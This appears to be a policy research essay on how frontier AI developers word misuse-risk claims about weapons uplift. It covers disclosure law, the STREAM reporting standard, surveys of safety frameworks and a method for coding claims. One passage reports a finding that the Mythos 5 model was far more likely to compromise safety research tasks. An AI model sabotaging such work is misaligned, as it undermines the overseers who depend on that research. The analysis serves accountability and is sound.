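On November 18, California released recommendations that go much further. The state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations aren't binding yet.

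Attestation has weaknesses even when the reviewer is honest. A developer that pays its reviewer may choose a more lenient one next time, and a reviewer who sees only the developer's records will miss whatever the developer has overlooked. Someone who had checked Anthropic's February 2026 report against the company's own list of surfaces would have missed the contractors' platforms. The reviewer needs access to the systems as well as the records, and should publish what they could not check.

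### What a developer can leave out today

The table shows how the laws in force in December 2026, on a plain reading, apply to the conditions a misuse-risk claim should state. The last column assumes the developer follows the EU Code.

| Condition | Public report in California | Public summary in the EU | Model Report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat actor | Can omit | Can omit | Implied by the risk scenarios, with no set attributes |
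| Baseline without the model | Can omit | Can omit | Human test scores where applicable, with no set baseline for uplift |
| Access level the tests assumed | Can omit, but must state general restrictions on use | Can omit | Must describe model versions and assumptions about use |
| Tools and effort | Can omit | Can omit | Must state |
| Safeguards on during the tests | Can omit | Can omit | Must compare risk with safeguards and with full elicitation |
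| Places where safeguards don't run | Can omit | Can omit | Must describe differences between versions |
| Date of the tests | Can omit, but must give the model's release date | Can omit | No explicit requirement |
| What would overturn the verdict | Can omit | Can omit | Must state |

A Californian developer could probably meet the risk-summary part of its duty with a paragraph like this invented one:

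*We assessed Model X for catastrophic biological risk under our published framework. It did not reach our threshold. One outside evaluator took part. We monitor use and block harmful requests.*

Every sentence could be true, and a reader still wouldn't know whether the company had tested a novice, an expert team or nobody. The reader might learn some of this from the framework if its threshold specifies an attacker, but the developer decides whether it does. This paragraph might violate the ban on misleading statements if it concealed a serious danger the company knew about, but that case would be harder to win than one against a false statement.

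Supporters of light rules have a reasonable argument. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench bad policies, while waiting leaves people exposed. SB 53 responds by having companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. According to the report, California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be. The American Enterprise Institute also argues that required transparency suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

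That is a good argument against fixing a particular test or passing score in law, because either could be out of date within a year. It is a weak argument against requiring a developer to name the attacker, access level, baseline and safeguards for each verdict, because the developer could still choose its own tests and could lawfully answer "not tested".

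## Counting how often published claims state their conditions

Developers in California and the EU can legally publish claims without stating most of the conditions, so they largely decide how often to state them. Several groups have measured parts of this practice, including how developers report individual tests.

### The STREAM checklist

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM, the reporting standard quoted earlier, with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It covers chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: the threat a test is relevant to, how testers built and graded it, elicitation, the model's performance, the baseline, and the developer's interpretation of the results. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for each it partly satisfies,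 and nothing otherwise. Four criteria bear most directly on the conditions of a claim.

| Criterion | Half a point | Full point also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Type of actor, route of misuse, AI abilities of concern | Which threat model each test informs, and why the test suits it |
| Model version | Which versions testers used, with full or reduced safeguards | How an earlier version's ability differs from the released model's |
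| Active safeguards | Which ones were on, and whether testers tried to get past them | How hard they tried, or why they didn't |
| Elicitation | Prompting, sampling, tools and scaffolding | Details such as how testers designed the prompts, and limits on tokens or time |

Information counts only if it is in the report itself. A developer that uses a public benchmark gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the benchmark's own paper, because McCaslin and colleagues want readers to have all the evidence in one place. They make an exception for sensitive details, which earn credit if an independent party has seen and attests to them.

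STREAM grades the reporting rather than the test, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if the report describes it properly. The threat-model criterion requires a report to state the type of actor but not their budget, deadline or group size, and none of the 28 criteria covers how the attacker would reach the model. The baseline criteria cover how well people do on the same test, but not what an attacker could manage without the model, because this version of STREAM leaves out uplift studies. A developer could therefore earn full marks without stating the attacker's access or the baseline for uplift.

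### Three reports from spring 2025

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts independently scored most of the tests, though only one made the first assessment of the Gemini report. They recorded the passages they relied on and a short reason for each score. All three researchers then reviewed the scores together, settled a few remaining disagreements by majority vote, and sent the results to the companies for comment. The three had helped write STREAM, so they knew what each criterion meant, but people who hadn't might have scored some items differently.

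They found that, of 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, eight were only ever partly met, and seven were not met by any report. The total is probably 23 rather than 28 because some criteria are alternatives. Three apply only to human graders and three only to automated ones, while three apply only if there is a human baseline and two only if there isn't. A test with one kind of grader and a human baseline therefore has 28 − 3 − 2 = 23 applicable criteria.

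The figure of 16 combines the best mark any test earned on each criterion. Individual tests scored much lower.

| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Laboratory protocol questions | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long written answers on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

The seven criteria that no report met included an example question from the test, full details of elicitation, and the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may withhold elicitation details because they could help attackers or have commercial value. Reporting on elicitation has since improved in places. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, for instance, Anthropic stated how many attempts, hours and tokens it allowed on the RNA design test.

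Leaving out a comparison can change how alarming a result looks. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed modest progress. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests, and the difference on the other three was plausibly within the margin of error. The virology comparison is rough because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

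The three reports were also among the best available. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, compared seven developers and found that only the three behind these reports had published quantitative results on chemical or biological risk. Meta mentioned tests without giving details, and DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI reported none. Including all seven developers in the count would have made the result considerably worse.

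### Twelve safety frameworks

Zhang looked at frameworks instead, copying out every description of an attacker in the policies of the twelve developers that had published one by April 21, 2026. A recount of the resulting table gives these totals:

| Risk | Frameworks that describe an actor | Frameworks that describe none |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 8 | 4 (Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia, xAI) |
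| Cyberattacks | 7 | 5 (the same four and Anthropic) |

Anthropic is absent from the cyber count because its policy has no cyber threshold. Frameworks that do describe an actor often give very little detail. One of G42's entries is "Even a determined actor", and OpenAI's entries on cyberattacks include "professional hackers". Of the 24 entries in the table, only Magic's entry on cyberattacks gives the attacker's budget in dollars. Anthropic's July policy now mentions a team with millions of dollars, so a strict count today would find at least two such entries.

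Another small problem is that Zhang's survey used the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework. Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, dates the next version to April 17, four days before Zhang's cut-off.

A bigger limitation is that the twelve policies in the count come mostly from companies that keep their best models closed. Zhang notes that major open-weight developers such as MiniMax and DeepSeek have largely not disclosed which attackers they have in mind. According to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, six companies promised a framework at the 2024 Seoul AI summit but had not published one, including the Chinese developers 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI. DeepSeek and Alibaba never made the promise. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has since co-written the open-weight framework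 discussed earlier.

Zhang's count is also limited to policies and doesn't cover claims about particular models. A company can define a novice carefully in its framework and then write "no meaningful uplift" in a system card without specifying the attacker, or it can leave the attacker vague in the framework and specify one in the system card.

Stelling and colleagues, from the French nonprofit SaferAI, scored the same twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher first scored most of the criteria and another scored governance, then two more checked the scores for consistency. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

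The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. Two findings are directly relevant to misuse-risk claims. Five of the twelve developers scored zero on matching their elicitation methods to realistic attackers, while OpenAI scored 90% and Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 75%. Eight scored 10% or less on defining thresholds with numbers. Stelling and colleagues give "meaningful uplift" as an example of the vague wording they found.

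These scores measure what companies promise in writing, so a careful company with a short document can score badly. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's policy as it stood before the February 2026 rewrite, so the 34% score doesn't apply to the current version.

### Reviews of system cards and safety claims

System cards are closer to the claims themselves. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises a review by a Norwegian research institute, which compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The reviewers checked how transparent the documents were and whether outsiders could verify their contents, but did not test any models.

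They found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because some depended on internal test software, very large computing budgets or settings that the public API doesn't offer. They saw similar practices at OpenAI and Google, but rated Anthropic more open than either about comparisons with competitors and test questions that had leaked into training data.

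Simula's sharpest criticism is about where the card puts information. The card includes a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, but Simula says Anthropic reported such regressions "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". This finding is about misalignment, but a misuse claim can have the same fault if its conditions are a hundred pages away. The review also found that Anthropic had added a measure that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without telling users. An outsider testing the public model could mistake the effect of such a safeguard for a limit on the model's ability.

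Simula's later summary, *State of AI in Norway*, rightly concludes that readers should not treat system cards as independent safety assurance. A card can still be a good record of what the developer tested.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, require authors to list every safety claim in a paper, state its scope, and identify the materials a reader would need to check it. Authors would publish those materials if they could do so safely, and otherwise show them to confidential reviewers. If confidential review was also impossible, authors could mention the claim as context but could not use it to argue that a model was "below threshold".

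That last rule is the most useful part because it penalizes secrecy. But the proposal would cover few of the claims discussed here, since developers make most of them in system cards and blog posts that no conference reviews. Vishwarupe and colleagues also judge, without having counted, that developers "almost never" publish the protocol and threshold behind a claim of no weapons uplift. The closest figure they cite is developers' average score of 40 out of 100 in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures openness in general.

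No published study seems to count how often misuse-risk claims state the actor, the access level and the safeguards together. No one seems to have counted these conditions in press statements or news reports either, where far more people read the claims than in system cards.

### Coding a single claim

A reader can check one claim in less than an hour against the six conditions listed at the start: actor, baseline, access, tools and effort, safeguards, and date.

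1. Pick the sentence that gives the verdict on how much the model helps. Copy it word for word, with the document's title and date.
2. For each condition, look for a passage that states it, and copy that too. If there is no passage to copy, the answer is no.
3. If the answer is yes, record where the passage is. It is "beside" the claim if it is in the same paragraph or a neighbouring one, and "elsewhere" if it is further away in the same document.
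4. If in doubt, choose the lower code. "Beside" is highest, then "elsewhere", then "not found".
5. Report two totals out of six, one for conditions beside the claim and one for conditions anywhere in the document.

The rule in step 4, that coders should prefer the lower score unless the evidence is explicit, comes from the codebook in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026). Coders also need to agree on what counts as a yes.

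| Condition | Enough for a yes | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A level of skill or resources | "Bad actors" |
| Baseline | What the actor has without the model | "Uplift" or "accelerate" alone |
| Access | App, API, fine-tuning, vetted access or weights | The model's name |
| Tools and effort | One tool, or a limit on time, money, tokens or attempts | "Extensive testing" |
| Safeguards | Which ones were on, or that none were | "Robust safeguards" |
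| Date | When the tests or the verdict took place | "Current models" |

One claim to score for practice comes from Anthropic's June system card for Mythos 5: "the unsafeguarded Mythos 5 can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This sentence alone scores two out of six. It states the safeguards (none) and the actor (well resourced, which only just passes). It doesn't state what the actors could do without the model, how they would get an unsafeguarded copy, which tools they would use or when Anthropic reached this view.

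A threshold label doesn't count as naming an actor. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic explains CB-1 as "relating to the synthesis of non-novel weapons", which describes the weapon but not the person making it. The threshold's definition counts only if the developer repeats it in the document. This requirement follows STREAM's rule about a single document, and it is also practical because frameworks change.

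Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive framework versions and compared the changes with each company's own account of them. The companies' accounts did not properly identify 64% of the material changes. The figure falls to 30% if mentioning the general type of commitment counts as identifying the change. Three-quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies were more likely to leave a weakening unidentified (70%) than a strengthening (52%). Someone who reads "below CB-2" and relies on last year's definition may therefore misunderstand the claim because the company gave no warning of the change.

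### Three claims from the second half of 2026

The first claim is from the September system card for Mythos 5.1, in which Anthropic said it had determined that the model does not cross CB-2. The second is from the August post on Fable 5's biology safeguards, in which Anthropic wrote that state weapons programmes "could be accelerated by access to the raw capabilities of frontier AI models". The third is from July, when Thinking Machines wrote that versions of the open-weight model Inkling trained to comply with harmful requests gave no new uplift and "remained comparable to existing open-weight models".

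| Condition | Mythos 5.1 card | Fable 5 post | Inkling post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Elsewhere | Beside | Not found |
| Baseline | Elsewhere | Not found | Beside |
| Access | Beside | Not found | Elsewhere |
| Tools and effort | Elsewhere | Not found | Not found |
| Safeguards | Beside | Beside | Beside |
| Date | Elsewhere | Elsewhere | Elsewhere |
| **Total beside the claim** | **2 of 6** | **2 of 6** | **2 of 6** |
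| **Total anywhere in the document** | **6 of 6** | **3 of 6** | **4 of 6** |

No second coder has checked these codes, so they are a demonstration and not a finding. Some of them are close calls:

- **Mythos 5.1.** The baseline gets a yes because the experts' rating scale starts from textbooks and a simple web search. That is the baseline for the ratings, though, and CB-2 itself has a different one (a world with only the AI models of 2023). Safeguards get a yes even though, as an earlier section described, the card contradicts itself about which version Anthropic tested.
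- **Fable 5.** "Raw capabilities" makes it clear that the safeguards are off, but a state could get there by stealing the weights or by evading the classifiers, so access gets a no. It is also hard to tell from the sentence whether the claim about acceleration comes from Anthropic or from the US intelligence assessment it has just cited.
- **Inkling.** The baseline is right there in the sentence, which is more than Anthropic manages in either of its claims. The post's lack of an attacker and a training budget, noted earlier, accounts for both of its "not found" codes.

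Each of the three claims has two of the six conditions stated beside it, but the pair is different for each claim. Only the Fable 5 sentence has an actor beside it, and only the Inkling sentence has a baseline. A published count should therefore include the code for each condition as well as the totals.

Whole-document totals favour long documents, because a system card of several hundred pages has room for everything. A blog post can't score as well on that measure, but it could on the other one, since stating six conditions takes about three sentences. SecureBio came close in the summary of its GPT-5.5 tests, where a single paragraph said that it had tested two pre-release versions between April 2 and April 9 with the API's biological content filter off.

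An open-weight developer can also state all six conditions. In the 2025 study of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues named the comparison models, the web browsing and the hostile training in the abstract, beside their conclusion. They described the attacker's skills and seven-figure budget later in the paper.

Restating a claim can also add conditions. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, the outside review that criticised the $50 budget, states that CB-2 concerns a well-resourced team just before it gives Anthropic's verdict. A reader of that passage learns who the verdict is about sooner than a reader of Anthropic's summary does.

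### From three claims to a proper count

Counting how often claims state their conditions requires a sample that isn't made up of memorable examples. A study could take every major model released in a year and code three documents for each: the system card, the company's launch announcement and the first news agency story. Comparing them would show which conditions are omitted before claims reach the public. It might also show that some are kept. The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!*, for example, states how customers could access both Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

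With 40 models, the margins of error would still be wide. If 24 of the 40 system cards named an actor next to the claim, the rate would be 60%, with a 95% interval from about 45% to 74%. The true uncertainty would be larger if a few companies released most of the models, because one company's cards tend to resemble each other.

Two people should code at least part of the sample independently. Simple agreement can flatter them, because two coders who both answer yes most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

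kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In an invented example, two coders each judge six conditions for 20 claims and agree on 102 of the 120 answers, or 85%. If each answers yes 70% of the time, they would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of answers by chance. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.64, which is decent but suggests that the rules for a yes need tightening.

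AI models could do much of the reading. In Zhu's study, a Claude model made the first pass through all 710 commitments, and Zhu then reviewed 244 individually. Repeat runs agreed closely, but they all used the same model and could share its mistakes. No human other than Zhu coded the data. A count of misuse-risk claims would need at least one independent human coder, especially if a company's own model was grading that company's documents.

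The results should also report the quality of documentation separately from the quality of evidence. Samadi scores how well a document supports its claim, and labels confidence in the evidence as high, medium or low, depending on how much of it outsiders can inspect or challenge. The Mythos 5.1 card could score six out of six on the first measure but only "medium" on the second, because much of the evidence behind its verdict consists of expert sessions that outsiders can't replay.
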